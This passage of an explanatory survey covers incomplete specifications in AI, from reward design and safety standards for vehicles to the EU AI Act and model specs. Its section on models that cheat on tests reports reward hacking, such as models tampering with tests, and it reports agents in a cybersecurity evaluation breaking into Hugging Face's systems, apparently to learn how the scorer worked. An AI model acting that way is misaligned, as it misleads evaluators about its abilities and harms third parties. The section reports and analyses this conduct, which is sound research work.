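The theorem applies only when the omitted attribute competes with the rewarded ones and the optimiser runs to the end with the objective fixed. It therefore doesn't imply that every incomplete objective ends in disaster, even though nearly every machine in use has one. Real training usually stops much earlier, and the pedestrian detector from the earlier sections can't sacrifice much by getting better at marking pictures.

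Whether an omission leads to harm also depends on the available actions. Suppose the delivery robot has a mechanical limiter that holds its speed to 6. The states (6, 4) and (6, 0) then both get the highest possible reward, although the value of (6, 0) is only 2.45. The limiter removes the incentive to reduce clearance but gives the robot no reason to keep it. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, the specification is still defective because one of its best-scoring behaviours is unacceptable, but this does not imply that the robot will choose that behaviour.

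Sienicki and Sienicki also give a condition under which an imperfect objective is fairly safe. Suppose that, on a common scale, the score and people's rating differ by at most ε for every behaviour open to the system. Then people would rate the highest-scoring behaviour at most 2ε below the one they rate highest. For example, if the score and the rating differ by at most 1 point out of 100, the loss is at most 2 points.

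The condition has to hold for every available behaviour, including those that only a powerful optimiser would find. Tests of the delivery robot between (4, 4) and (6, 4) would have shown speed and value rising together. An error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the behaviours that optimisation finds. If people's stated evaluation itself leaves out something critical, staying close to it gives little assurance against harm.

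The same arithmetic suggests two ways to stop the decline. One is to require the robot to keep clearance at 4, in which case it speeds up to 6 and stays there. Holding omitted attributes constant is difficult, though, because nobody has a list of them. The other is for people to revise the objective as they go. At (6, 4), a small increase in clearance is worth about 0.25 per unit and a small increase in speed about 0.20, so the designers should switch the reward to clearance, and the robot would move towards (5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated revisions like this improve the outcome if the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world too quickly for people to react. Without the assumption about waste, the robot could destroy a lot of clearance for a tiny gain in speed, and the only choice with a guaranteed result would be to switch it off at once.

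Economists have long studied employers who pay for what they can measure and contracts that cannot cover every outcome. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects that work to AI reward design and to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise it. Sienicki and Sienicki summarise several ways this can happen. Picking the highest scores favours cases where measurement error raised the score. Optimisation can lead into regions where the measure no longer tracks the goal, or can change the relation between the two. Other people can adapt to the measure, as students do when they learn what an exam rewards. Only some of these involve an omitted attribute, so listing everything people value would not make a proxy safe.

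### Models that cheat on tests

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score through a loophole in the objective, without doing the task as people intended. For example, the scoring rule for a programming task might check only whether certain tests pass, and not whether the program solves the problem. A model that tampers with the tests then gets full marks. The people who wrote the task didn't want this, but their scoring rule didn't exclude it.

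Recent models cheat on tests often enough to make their abilities hard to measure. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

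The larger figure is about 24 times the smaller one, although both come from the same model and the same answers, counted under different rules. METR does not regard the June figures as robust, and it had already called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 270 hours is not a reliable measure of ability. The comparison still shows that cheating was common enough on METR's longer tasks to decide the result, and that anyone who scored the answers by outcome alone would have badly misjudged what the model could do.

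Researchers have warned of reward hacking for years, so a developer in 2026 has no excuse for being surprised that it happens. The particular loophole is harder to foresee, because the same ability that lets a more capable model find better solutions nobody had thought of also lets it find loopholes that a weaker model would have missed. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an unexpected strategy may be acceptable. Somebody has to look at what the model did, because the score will be high whether or not the strategy is acceptable.

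Cheating on a test can harm people who rely on the result, and the methods used to cheat can harm others. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR judged that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Incomplete objectives may not explain all of this. A learned system does not necessarily maximise the criterion used to train it, and it may behave in use in ways that no reading of that criterion would predict. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore want investigators to trace each failure to the specification, what the system learned, how it carried out the task, or some interaction among these. Outside researchers can rarely do this for a commercial model because they would need to know how the company rewarded it during training.

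## How research, standards and law describe the risk

To trace a failure to the specification, an investigator has to decide what counts as the specification. For the braking system, it could be the software requirements, everything the car's makers had in mind, the objective in the training program, or the purpose printed in the owner's manual. Researchers, standards committees and lawmakers have chosen differently, and their choices largely determine what they blame for the gap and what they want done about it.

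### A component that engineers cannot trace to a hazard

Salay and Czarnecki call the lack of a specification an obstacle to safety assurance, the work of showing that a system is safe enough. This is a narrower claim than saying that missing requirements cause accidents. They explain that engineers who follow ISO 26262 rely on the rigour of their work as grounds for believing that the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than focusing on measuring and lowering a program's error rate. A component without a complete specification therefore leaves the safety case incomplete, even if the component rarely makes a mistake.

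They attribute the problem to human categories such as "pedestrian", which rules can only partly define. They propose a decision gate before any training, where engineers ask whether they can specify the safety requirement completely. If they can, they must write an ordinary program. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" fails this test, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" passes, because engineers can program it using radar or laser sensors. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, a car that only needs to avoid people can sometimes use the obstacle requirement instead, but a car that cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles still has to know which of them is a person.

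Where engineers do need a learned component, Salay and Czarnecki ask for the two documents described earlier, a partial specification and a set of requirements for the data. For a yes/no detector F, engineers can approach the concept from two sides. A sufficient condition C guarantees a yes, and a necessary condition N holds for every yes:

x meets C ⇒ F(x) = yes

F(x) = yes ⇒ x meets N

In their example, an object meets C if it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and in a standing posture, and it meets N if it is less than 8 feet tall. These conditions are very likely to give the right answer for standing people and for very tall objects. They leave open everything that meets N but not C, including a person in a wheelchair and a fire hydrant.

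The conditions also rely on words like "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to define in brightness values than "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest describing the body in a form closer to the image, such as a jointed wire frame that a program can compare with a picture. One successful method of this kind still learns part of its description from examples, so the specification keeps some of the original difficulty.

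*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveys ways to gather evidence that learned components are safe enough. It deals more with data than with written requirements. In the revised 2021 journal version, Ashmore and colleagues explain that developers start with a set of requirements and then collect data that "encode the requirements", so the data set can be incomplete. They also added to the introduction that the survey focuses on components built from "incomplete training data".

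Ashmore and colleagues judge a data set's completeness against four overlapping sets of inputs: everything the model can accept, what it should expect in ordinary use, what it may receive when another part of the system fails, and what an attacker may send. A fly on the camera lens belongs to ordinary use, and a cracked lens to failure. Developers can also search for large regions of the input space that contain no samples. For example, they could plot their training pictures by brightness and by the height of the person's head above the road. An empty corner where both values are low would show that they had no pictures of people lying down at night. But developers would find this gap only if they had chosen head height as an axis, and Ashmore and colleagues list measuring completeness for ordinary use as an open challenge.

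Incomplete data and incomplete requirements need different remedies. If a data set falls short of its requirements, adding pictures can fix it. But if the requirements never mention people lying down, a data set can meet every requirement and still include no one lying down. Ashmore and colleagues allow for some correction of this, since the results of one round of verification may inform the requirements for the next.

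### Intentions wider than the document

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines the semantic gap as the difference between people's intentions for a system, which are implicit and ambiguous, and the explicit specification that engineers build from. On this view, a specification can be internally complete in Jaffe and Leveson's sense and still fall far short of those intentions.

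Some researchers trace incomplete specification to three root causes: the environment is complex and unpredictable, so is the system itself, and people transfer decisions to the system.

Transferring decisions from the driver to the system can widen the gap even if the roads stay the same. When a person is driving, engineers can leave unusual cases out of the specification because the driver will deal with them. Without a driver, the specification has to cover every case, including those with no completely safe action. Burton and colleagues give the example of a car that meets an obstacle in its lane beside a solid centre line. Crossing the line breaks a traffic law, but other drivers may expect it, so a car that obeys the law risks being hit from behind. Engineers have to decide in advance what a human driver would decide on the spot. Rueß and Burton, who adopt the same three causes, add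 that some transferred decisions depend on intuition or ethical judgement, which they consider impossible to specify.

Developers can use machine learning to train behaviour that they cannot specify. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the problem, because engineers who no longer have to derive a specification must instead demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intention. They give the example of a model that assigns an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, although a person would see no difference between the frames.

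The second case is AI Clinician, a system that advises doctors on treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in intensive care. It uses 48 variables to assign a patient to one of 750 states. For each four-hour step, it recommends one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. Doctors want to cure the patient, but the system's formal aim is to choose treatments that will probably move the patient into states with higher scores. It uses only the patient's present recorded state, whereas a doctor would also consider the patient's history and examine the patient. The doctor has the final say, but a busy doctor may accept the advice without questioning it, in which case the system has in effect made the decision.

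Each cause suggests a restriction. A company can simplify the environment by confining its cars to districts for which it has detailed maps. It can keep the system manageable by giving learned components only narrow jobs and checking them with additional sensors, though this adds many more parts. It can hand over fewer decisions by keeping a safety driver or having the car stop at the side of the road when a situation is unclear. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that such restrictions reduce what the system can do, and they expect developers to relax them as evidence accumulates. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) still describe gaps in assurance in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, and they expect a combination of new methods to only partly reduce them.

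A restriction can also create a new omission. AI Clinician's developers simplified its environment by limiting it to data in the electronic record. Patients lose some fluid in ways that nobody can record electronically, so the system may recommend more fluid when a doctor could see that the patient already has too much.

The two cases illustrate the three causes but do not show how much each one contributes. The causes are also connected. Burton and colleagues explain that cars need more kinds of sensors and more complex software in cities because city streets are complex. At least some of the system's complexity is therefore a response to the environment, and whether system complexity should count as a root cause is debatable.

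The same causes make it harder to decide who should answer for an accident. People normally deserve blame for harm only if they controlled the action and understood its likely consequences. Engineers who could not work out what the car should do at the solid line may have done neither. Burton and colleagues call this the responsibility gap. They also describe a liability gap, the risk that injured people bear their own losses because no manufacturer, operator or user is legally liable.

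### Objectives that leave something out

Many AI researchers start from the objective that a program optimises rather than from a requirements document. In their 2017 paper *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim conclude that when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, people need a system that can explain its outputs in terms they understand.

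"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes incompleteness from uncertainty. If a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in snow, engineers are uncertain whether it will detect a particular pedestrian, but they can measure the error rate and plan for it. If the specification omits flooded streets because nobody thought of them, engineers have no error rate to plan for.

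Doshi-Velez and Kim give several reasons why a problem statement may remain incomplete. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. An idea such as fairness may be too abstract to encode. The objective may be only a proxy, as when a medical system optimises cholesterol levels without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. Two goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways people want to resolve case by case.

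Explanations help because a person can object to a bad reason even if no written rule excludes it. For example, a reviewer who learns that a pedestrian detector relies on crosswalk stripes can see the danger without a requirement about crosswalks. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider explanations unnecessary if mistakes have no serious consequences or if people have studied and tested the problem well enough to trust the system. They cite postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as systems that operate without them.

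An explanation is useful for this purpose only if it is accurate. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish explanations of a model's actual reasoning from learned descriptions of how a person might justify the same answer. They reject the justifications as a basis for assurance, though people may find them easier to follow. Explanations are probably most useful to people who review a system before release. After the Tempe crash, investigators could read the sequence of classifications, but an operator could hardly have used a list that kept changing within five seconds.

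Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, from 2018, compare a reward function to an incomplete contract. Economists and legal scholars have long studied why contracts leave things out, and the paper draws on their reasons:

- People fail to think of everything that might happen.
- Working out and writing another clause can cost more than it seems to be worth.
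- A court may be unable to observe or verify what the clause refers to.
- The parties may plan to renegotiate, or to let a court or another outsider fill the gap later.
- One party may keep quiet because raising the subject would reveal private information.

Several of these have close counterparts in AI, where designers overlook situations, save effort, want things they cannot express in code, and expect to revise the reward after seeing what the system does.

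On this account, some omissions are deliberate and reasonable, a possibility that the descriptions from safety engineering mostly pass over. Let c be the cost of writing and checking a clause, p the probability that the case will arise, and L the additional loss if it arises without the clause. Leaving the clause out saves money on average if

c > p × L

Suppose a clause for a delivery robot costs €2,000 and would prevent a €500,000 loss that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring. The expected loss is €500, so the owner of a single robot might sensibly leave the clause out. A manufacturer that sells 2,500 identical robots faces an expected loss of €1.25 million, but the clause still costs only €2,000. Omitting a clause can therefore be reasonable in a contract with one worker but careless in software that runs on thousands of machines. This calculation covers only cases that somebody has thought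 of.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply many of the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room with a vase in its path. A human worker with the same instruction would walk around the vase, knowing that the employer would object to breaking it and that other people would agree. The robot has only its reward, which doesn't depend on the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that AI systems will need some way to use the norms that surround a contract, and they also draw on economics for advice on incentives that reward only the measurable part of a job.

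The comparison explains what robots lack better than it explains how to provide it. Nobody has a complete list of social norms, so a system would presumably have to learn them from examples, which wouldn't cover every norm either.

### Two insufficiencies and a list of risk sources

Standards committees need terms that an assessor can apply to a particular product. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, but a car can hit somebody while every part works as designed. ISO 21448, which came out in June 2022, deals with such cases under the heading "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It recognises two weaknesses:

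- An insufficiency of specification is a specification that is incomplete or inadequate and can contribute to a hazard.
- A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation that can contribute to a hazard although the specification is adequate.

Requirements that omit people lying in the road are an example of an insufficiency of specification, while a camera that low sun can blind is an example of a performance insufficiency. Either weakness leads to a hazard only when a triggering condition activates it, as in Burton's causal chain.

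Some failures, such as the earlier example of the man in a dark raincoat, could come under either heading. Engineers use the same process of analysis, improvement and testing for both weaknesses, so a wrong label matters less than it might seem.

In this process, engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and try to shrink both hazardous groups. A road with one lane flooded and the next passable might have been an unknown hazard before the Atlanta storm. It became a known hazard once a robotaxi got stuck there, and a successful correction would make it a known scenario without unreasonable risk. Engineers can test known scenarios directly, but they have to look for unknown ones by exploring, driving long distances and monitoring cars in use, and they can only estimate how many remain.

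*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) offers a theory of why specifications are incomplete, though ISO 21448 can be applied without one. Burton and McDermid argue that more automation in an open context, together with the use of AI, leads to complexity, which leads to uncertainty in the assurance process. They consider this particularly true of the risks that ISO 21448 addresses.

Later documents partly addressed the limits of early work on SOTIF. Burton and colleagues observed in 2019 that this work concentrated on driver assistance. The 2022 standard also covers higher levels of automation. Salay and Czarnecki noted in 2018 that the SOTIF draft covered hazards and the vehicle as a whole but set no requirements for software development like those in ISO 26262.

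ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers much of that gap for AI in series-production road vehicles. It addresses unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs of an AI component, systematic errors or random hardware errors. Developers derive the component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, set requirements for the data, and use the resulting evidence to argue that the component is safe enough. This approach resembles the one Salay and Czarnecki proposed. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a provisional document that ISO normally keeps for three years and can renew once. ISO has until December 2027 to decide what happens to ISO/PAS 8800.

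ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, is meant for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It adapts general risk management guidance to AI and sets no requirements that a company could be certified against. An annex lists possible sources of risk, including the complexity of the environment, a lack of transparency, the level of automation and the readiness of the technology, but it has no separate heading for incomplete specification.

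Leone de Castris's *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, which draws on this standard and three other frameworks, explains that the complexity of the environment defines the range of situations a system can face, and that the system may behave in unintended ways in a situation it was not designed for. The annex therefore warns organisations about a condition that makes omissions likely, but they have to find the omissions themselves.

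He also points out that the standard defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Product safety rules define it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A company that considered only its own objectives might record a missing requirement about people in the road as a small financial risk, although those people could be severely harmed.

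*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a large research catalogue, sorts 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks into 24 subdomains, but it likewise has no separate category for incomplete specification. It mentions reward hacking under AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, and it has another subdomain for systems that lack capability or robustness. An omitted requirement could fit either, depending on what the system does as a result. The repository separately classifies causes, including by whether a risk occurs before or after deployment. An unwritten requirement is hard to place there too, because people omit it before deployment and the system does harm afterwards.

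### A purpose that the provider states

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, relies on a system's intended purpose and does not require a complete specification of its behaviour. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends for the system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, states this purpose in the instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation.

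Two central duties for high-risk systems, risk management and data quality, depend on this statement. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended, evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and take account of later monitoring results. Its data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. It must also state its assumptions about what the data represent, which would belong in Jackson and Zave's W, and identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance.

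The Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use. If a provider states that German hospitals will use its system to select nurses, an assessor can ask whether the data include applicants who trained abroad. Without a stated purpose, the assessor could not judge whether the data were complete, because no data set is complete for every use. Much like a car's operational design domain, the purpose limits the situations that the provider has to consider. It doesn't determine which nurse should rank higher, so the harder part of the specification can remain open.

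The duty to consider foreseeable misuse limits what a provider can gain by stating a system's purpose narrowly. If the instructions mention only selecting nurses, but hospitals will obviously use the system to select doctors too, the provider must still consider that use.

These direct duties mostly do not apply to the pedestrian detector in a car. For vehicles that need type approval, the Act leaves the detailed rules to EU vehicle law and requires the European Commission to take the Act's AI requirements into account when it makes those rules.

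General-purpose models have no single intended purpose. The EU AI Act defines them by their ability to perform a wide range of tasks and gives their makers separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. Makers must document the tasks they intend a model to perform and the types of system that can include it, and must tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, makers must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, even though they cannot know every way a model will be used.

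A general-purpose model gets a specific purpose only when another company builds a product with it. A company that uses such a model to rank nurses states that purpose and takes on the provider's duties for the finished system. It may have to judge whether the system suits nursing applications even though it did not choose the model's original training data. The Act requires providers and suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. A supplier cannot share information it never had, such as how the model treats nursing certificates that nobody tested. The company can test its own product, but a model update can change behaviour that nobody specified, as Yang and colleagues found with prompts.

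The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For now, a provider that describes its system's purpose vaguely does not breach these duties, although other law on product safety and liability still applies.

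### The descriptions compared

Descriptions of the risk differ more in the causes they give than in the remedies. In most of them, the remedy is to restrict how the system is used, write down more of what people want from it, or keep checking it after release.

| Description | What is incomplete | What causes it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salay and Czarnecki | Safety requirements for a learned component | Rules can only partly define human categories | Ordinary programs where possible; otherwise partial specifications and data requirements |
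| Ashmore and colleagues | Training data that should encode the requirements | Samples do not cover all relevant inputs | Targeted collection, added samples and checks for empty regions |
| Burton and colleagues | The explicit specification, compared with people's intentions | Complex environments, complex systems and the transfer of decisions | Restrictions on use, on learned components and on the decisions handed over |
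| Doshi-Velez and Kim | The formal statement of the problem | Unlisted situations, abstract values, proxy objectives and unsettled trade-offs | Explanations that people can examine |
| Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield | The reward function | Oversight, cost, things nobody can express or verify, and deliberate postponement | Use of surrounding norms; better-designed incentives |
| ISO 21448 | The specification of the intended function, alongside limits in performance | No general cause; a triggering condition turns the weakness into a hazard | Analysis, changes to the function, testing and monitoring |
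| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements and evidence for AI components in vehicles | Insufficient outputs and errors in AI components are the source of risk | Derived requirements, data requirements and an assurance argument |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | No separate entry for incomplete specification | Complexity of the environment is among the listed risk sources | Risk management throughout the system's life |
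| EU AI Act | Risk analysis or data, judged against the intended purpose | No general cause | A stated purpose, analysis of foreseeable misuse, suitable data and monitoring |

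## What happens when the gap is narrowed

Most of these remedies change something around the learned model, such as the task, the conditions of use or the written requirements, rather than the model itself. They usually make the product less useful or introduce a new assumption that somebody has to check.

### A robot arm that may grip only workpieces

The most direct remedy is to replace the task with an easier one. Steimers and Schneider (2022), in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, describe a robot arm that works beside people and should not reach for a human. Deep learning can already do this fairly reliably, they write, but the task remains complex because humans vary so much in appearance. They suggest instead letting the arm grip only certain workpieces. Engineers can describe a workpiece completely, so the software has far fewer cases to handle, and Steimers and Schneider consider the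 original goal still met.

Their reasoning seems to be that the arm grips only workpieces, no workpiece is a human, and so the arm never grips a human. That would be valid if a gripper closed on one object at a time, but it closes on whatever is between its jaws. If a worker's hand is resting on a workpiece, the software may correctly recognise the workpiece and close the jaws on both. Under the original rule, the software would have had to check for the hand. In Jackson and Zave's scheme, the new S delivers R only if W also includes the assumption that nothing except the workpiece is between the jaws.

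Engineers can restore the protection without returning to the original task. They could let the gripper close only when the camera sees the workpiece's whole outline with clear space around it. This would protect a hand on top of the workpiece, which would break the outline, but not a finger underneath. They could also put the workpieces behind a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the arm when anything interrupts it. Neither measure requires engineers to define a human being, just as Salay and Czarnecki's obstacle requirement does not require them to define a pedestrian. Both reduce output, because the arm will also stop for an oily rag or a workpiece that lies partly under another.

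A robot arm that is allowed to grip only workpieces can still hit somebody on its way to one, so it needs a separate limit on speed or force. Some tasks have no such substitute rule, since a robot that lifts patients out of bed has to reach for humans. Where a substitute exists, it is probably the best remedy, because engineers no longer need the concept they couldn't define.

### Limits on where a system may work

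An operational design domain keeps the task the same but limits the conditions in which the system must perform it. If the domain excludes snow, engineers can assume the roads are dry or wet, which makes the braking distance much easier to specify.

Waymo's robotaxis are a well-documented deployment under limits of this kind. The company reports that they have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but this doesn't show how much the limits contributed, and some of the human driving presumably took place in weather that kept the robotaxis parked. The limits can also interrupt service, as in May 2026, when Waymo suspended it in six cities.

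Someone or something also has to detect when a car has left its domain. In Atlanta, this depended partly on the weather service, whose warning came too late. The car's own sensors would have been quicker, but they would have had to tell deep water from a wet road, which is much of the problem the limit was meant to avoid. Steimers and Schneider warn that a system may leave its specified limits during operation because the specification is vague and incomplete.

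Invented figures can illustrate how reliably a company must detect when conditions fall outside its cars' domain. Suppose the domain excludes heavy rain, which falls 2% of the time, and the company's check recognises 95% of the hours of heavy rain. Cars then drive outside their domain 0.1% of the time. For 2,500 cars that each drive 20 hours a day, this averages 50 hours a day, nearly all of them on stormy days. If the check also mistakes 1% of the other hours for heavy rain, the company loses about 2.9% of its service hours, a third of them when there is no heavy rain. A stricter check would reduce the 50 hours but probably increase the false alarms.

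Burton expects that for many applications, a convincing safety argument will require narrowing the scenarios further or accepting that the function is available less often. How far a company can restrict the function depends on its customers, since stopping for rain would be a nuisance in a robotaxi but would make an ambulance useless.

### The same idea for general-purpose AI

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes operational design domains for all AI systems, including models that produce text and images. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model as such, because it has too many possible uses. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and issue no certificate for vehicles in general.

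Weather and road type mean little for a language model, so Khlaaf replaces them with five categories:

- the application, from a list of 17 areas such as health, law and finance
- the people involved, including users, the people whose data the system processes, and anyone assigned to supervise it
- the routes by which harm can enter or spread, such as training data, sensors and user interfaces
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and migration status
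- the organisation's assets, such as data and computing equipment

Assessors then look for hazards within the stated domain and rate each by its probability and severity. A model that serves several applications needs a separate assessment for each. For the hospital that ranks nurses, the assessors would consider recruitment, applicants and hospital staff, uploaded certificates, and applicants' nationality or disability. They would not have to check whether the model gives safe advice about explosives.

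Khlaaf also distinguishes safety from whether a system does what its makers intend. A system can meet its specification and still harm people, because the intention may be harmful or have side effects. On this view, a company that closed the specification gap entirely would still need a risk assessment.

Her paper sets out a position but doesn't test it on a deployed product. The main practical difficulty is again detection. A car can measure its speed and position, but a chat service assessed only for recruitment may receive a medical question in the next message. Its provider can restrict the interface, for instance to a form that accepts only certificates, and this works much like a fence around a robot. With an open text box, another model has to recognise questions outside the domain, and that model has its own specification gap.

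Developers can also take a component outside the domain it was built for by reusing it. Steimers and Schneider give the example of a system that identifies people in photographs on social networks. If it is reused for a safety function in a factory, it may fail to recognise workers in protective equipment, because its training data contained no images of people dressed that way. The safety function also needs higher precision.

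### A contract for the pedestrian detector

Within a chosen domain, engineers can still write down part of what the detector must do. Burton recommends a safety contract, which consists of assumptions A about the input and guarantees G about the output:

for every input i, if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds

Here M is the learned model together with any checks that follow it. Like Salay and Czarnecki's partial specifications, the contract doesn't define the right output for each picture, and it may tolerate some errors. Burton notes that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too superficial for this purpose. Engineers also have to specify what counts as a pedestrian, the distance and degree of occlusion at which the system must still detect one, and how many misses in a row are tolerable.

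The braking example supplies the last of these numbers. At 50 km/h, the car stops 3.4 metres short of a pedestrian who enters its path 20 metres ahead. If the camera takes ten pictures a second, the car covers 1.4 metres between pictures. After two misses it still stops within about 19 metres, but after three it needs almost 21. A possible contract is therefore:

- A: the car is travelling at 50 km/h or less, and a pedestrian at least half visible has entered its path 20 metres or more ahead.
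- G: the system detects the pedestrian in at least one of the first three pictures.

If the controller avoids false alarms by waiting for a second picture to confirm the first, the margin allows only one miss. Burton points out that a system usually has several safety goals whose criteria can conflict, so engineers have to look for the best compromise.

Because the contract covers every input, a single sequence of pictures that satisfies A and violates G is enough to break it. Nobody can prove the absence of such a sequence for a realistic camera system. Burton therefore falls back on a weaker form, his criterion for acceptable safety, which amounts to

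P(G holds | A holds) ≥ AC

With a minimum probability AC of 0.9999, the detector may fail in one encounter out of 10,000. Testers would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the detector meets this minimum.

A buyer who compares detectors only by the share of pictures they miss can choose the wrong one, because the weaker contract counts only consecutive misses as a failure. Suppose one detector misses 4% of pictures at random. It misses three in a row with probability 0.04³, or 0.0064%, which is below the permitted 0.01%. A second detector misses only 1% of pictures, but these are all the pictures of certain people, so it fails in 1% of encounters, a hundred times the permitted rate.

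Occlusion shows how a company can meet a contract without making the street safer. Suppose the detector fails in 0.5 of every 10,000 encounters with people who are at least half visible, and in 100 of every 10,000 with people who are between 30% and 50% visible. If the second group makes up 5% of all these encounters, the overall rate is

0.95 × 0.00005 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00055

or 5.5 failures in 10,000. The detector fails the contract if A includes the second group and passes if A leaves it out. The same children step out from behind the same parked cars in either case. An assessor therefore has to examine the assumptions as closely as the test results.

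A detector that never recognises wheelchair users can still satisfy AC = 0.9999 if wheelchair users account for only one encounter in 20,000. Burton allows for guarantees about how errors are distributed, including equal error rates across classes of input. Engineers could use such a guarantee to protect wheelchair users, but only after somebody had thought of them as a class. Burton leaves the argument that A stays true in operation to another part of the safety case.

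### Requirements taken from human eyesight

A contract needs thresholds, such as how much frost on the lens a detector should tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) obtains them by testing people, on the principle that a change in a picture should not affect the machine's answer if it does not affect a person's. Nobody has to define the object in the picture, which avoids much of the difficulty with words like "pedestrian".

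The experiment used photographs with and without cars. The researchers checked a list of computer vision hazards for changes that could cause accidents, then altered the photographs in eight ways, including blur, frost, noise and changes in contrast. About 2,000 people took part online. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose between "car" and "not car". Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The main set of photographs produced 80,000 answers.

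The researchers measured how much each alteration degraded a picture on a scale from 0 (no visible loss) towards 1. They then looked for the point at which people's answers became significantly worse, and used it as the limit t in a requirement:

accuracy on pictures altered by up to t ≥ accuracy on the originals

For frost, t was 0.84. A second requirement, for consistency, is that within a similar limit (0.91 for frost), the model must keep its original answer, right or wrong, as often as it does when the change is barely noticeable.

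None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but some came close. A standard ResNet-50 recognised cars with an accuracy of 99.57% on the original pictures and 99.07% on frosted ones. On a second set of much smaller, blurrier pictures, an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 99.56% to 95.67%. Testing against the requirements also revealed a weakness that accuracy alone did not show. One classifier ranked second of seven for accuracy on heavily compressed pictures but last for keeping its answers the same.

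Hu and colleagues estimate that people need about 1,000 seconds to view the pictures for one kind of alteration, compared with 600,000 seconds to label a typical training set. The first figure counts only the fifth of a second that each picture was on screen, so the real time saving is smaller. The limits held when the researchers recalculated them from random subsets of the pictures but did not apply to the second set, where the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A carmaker that fits a camera with a different resolution may therefore have to repeat the experiment.

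A larger weakness is that both requirements compare a model's results on altered pictures with its own results on the originals. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a classifier satisfies the accuracy requirement by recognising one of three original pictures and a third of the brightened versions. Likewise, a detector can satisfy the consistency requirement if it misses a person lying on the road both in clear weather and in frost. The method specifies how a detector should handle worse pictures of familiar things, but not how it should handle unfamiliar things, because altering a photograph of a standing man doesn't produce one of a man lying down.

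Human performance may also be the wrong standard. People see poorly at night, and a car with radar could do better, but it would not have to if the requirement covered only what people can see.

### Written rules for general-purpose models

Most requests to a language model have no counterpart to frost and blur. The companies that build these models instead describe the behaviour they want in long public documents, which also guide training. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions above a user's. It also includes many specific rules with examples. Anthropic's constitution, which the company rewrote in January 2026, relies more on explaining values and reasons and leaves more to the model's judgement. Both documents also contain hard constraints that the model must never violate.

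In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations that model specifications fail to settle. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for the board promising that a move to the cloud will definitely save 50%, without any caveats. The researchers gave the requests to twelve models from four companies and scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value.

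Of more than 300,000 requests, over 220,000 produced a significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 produced disagreement among most of the models. Every request was designed to force a choice, so these figures don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use. Models from different companies also follow different documents, so their disagreement alone doesn't show that any document is incomplete.

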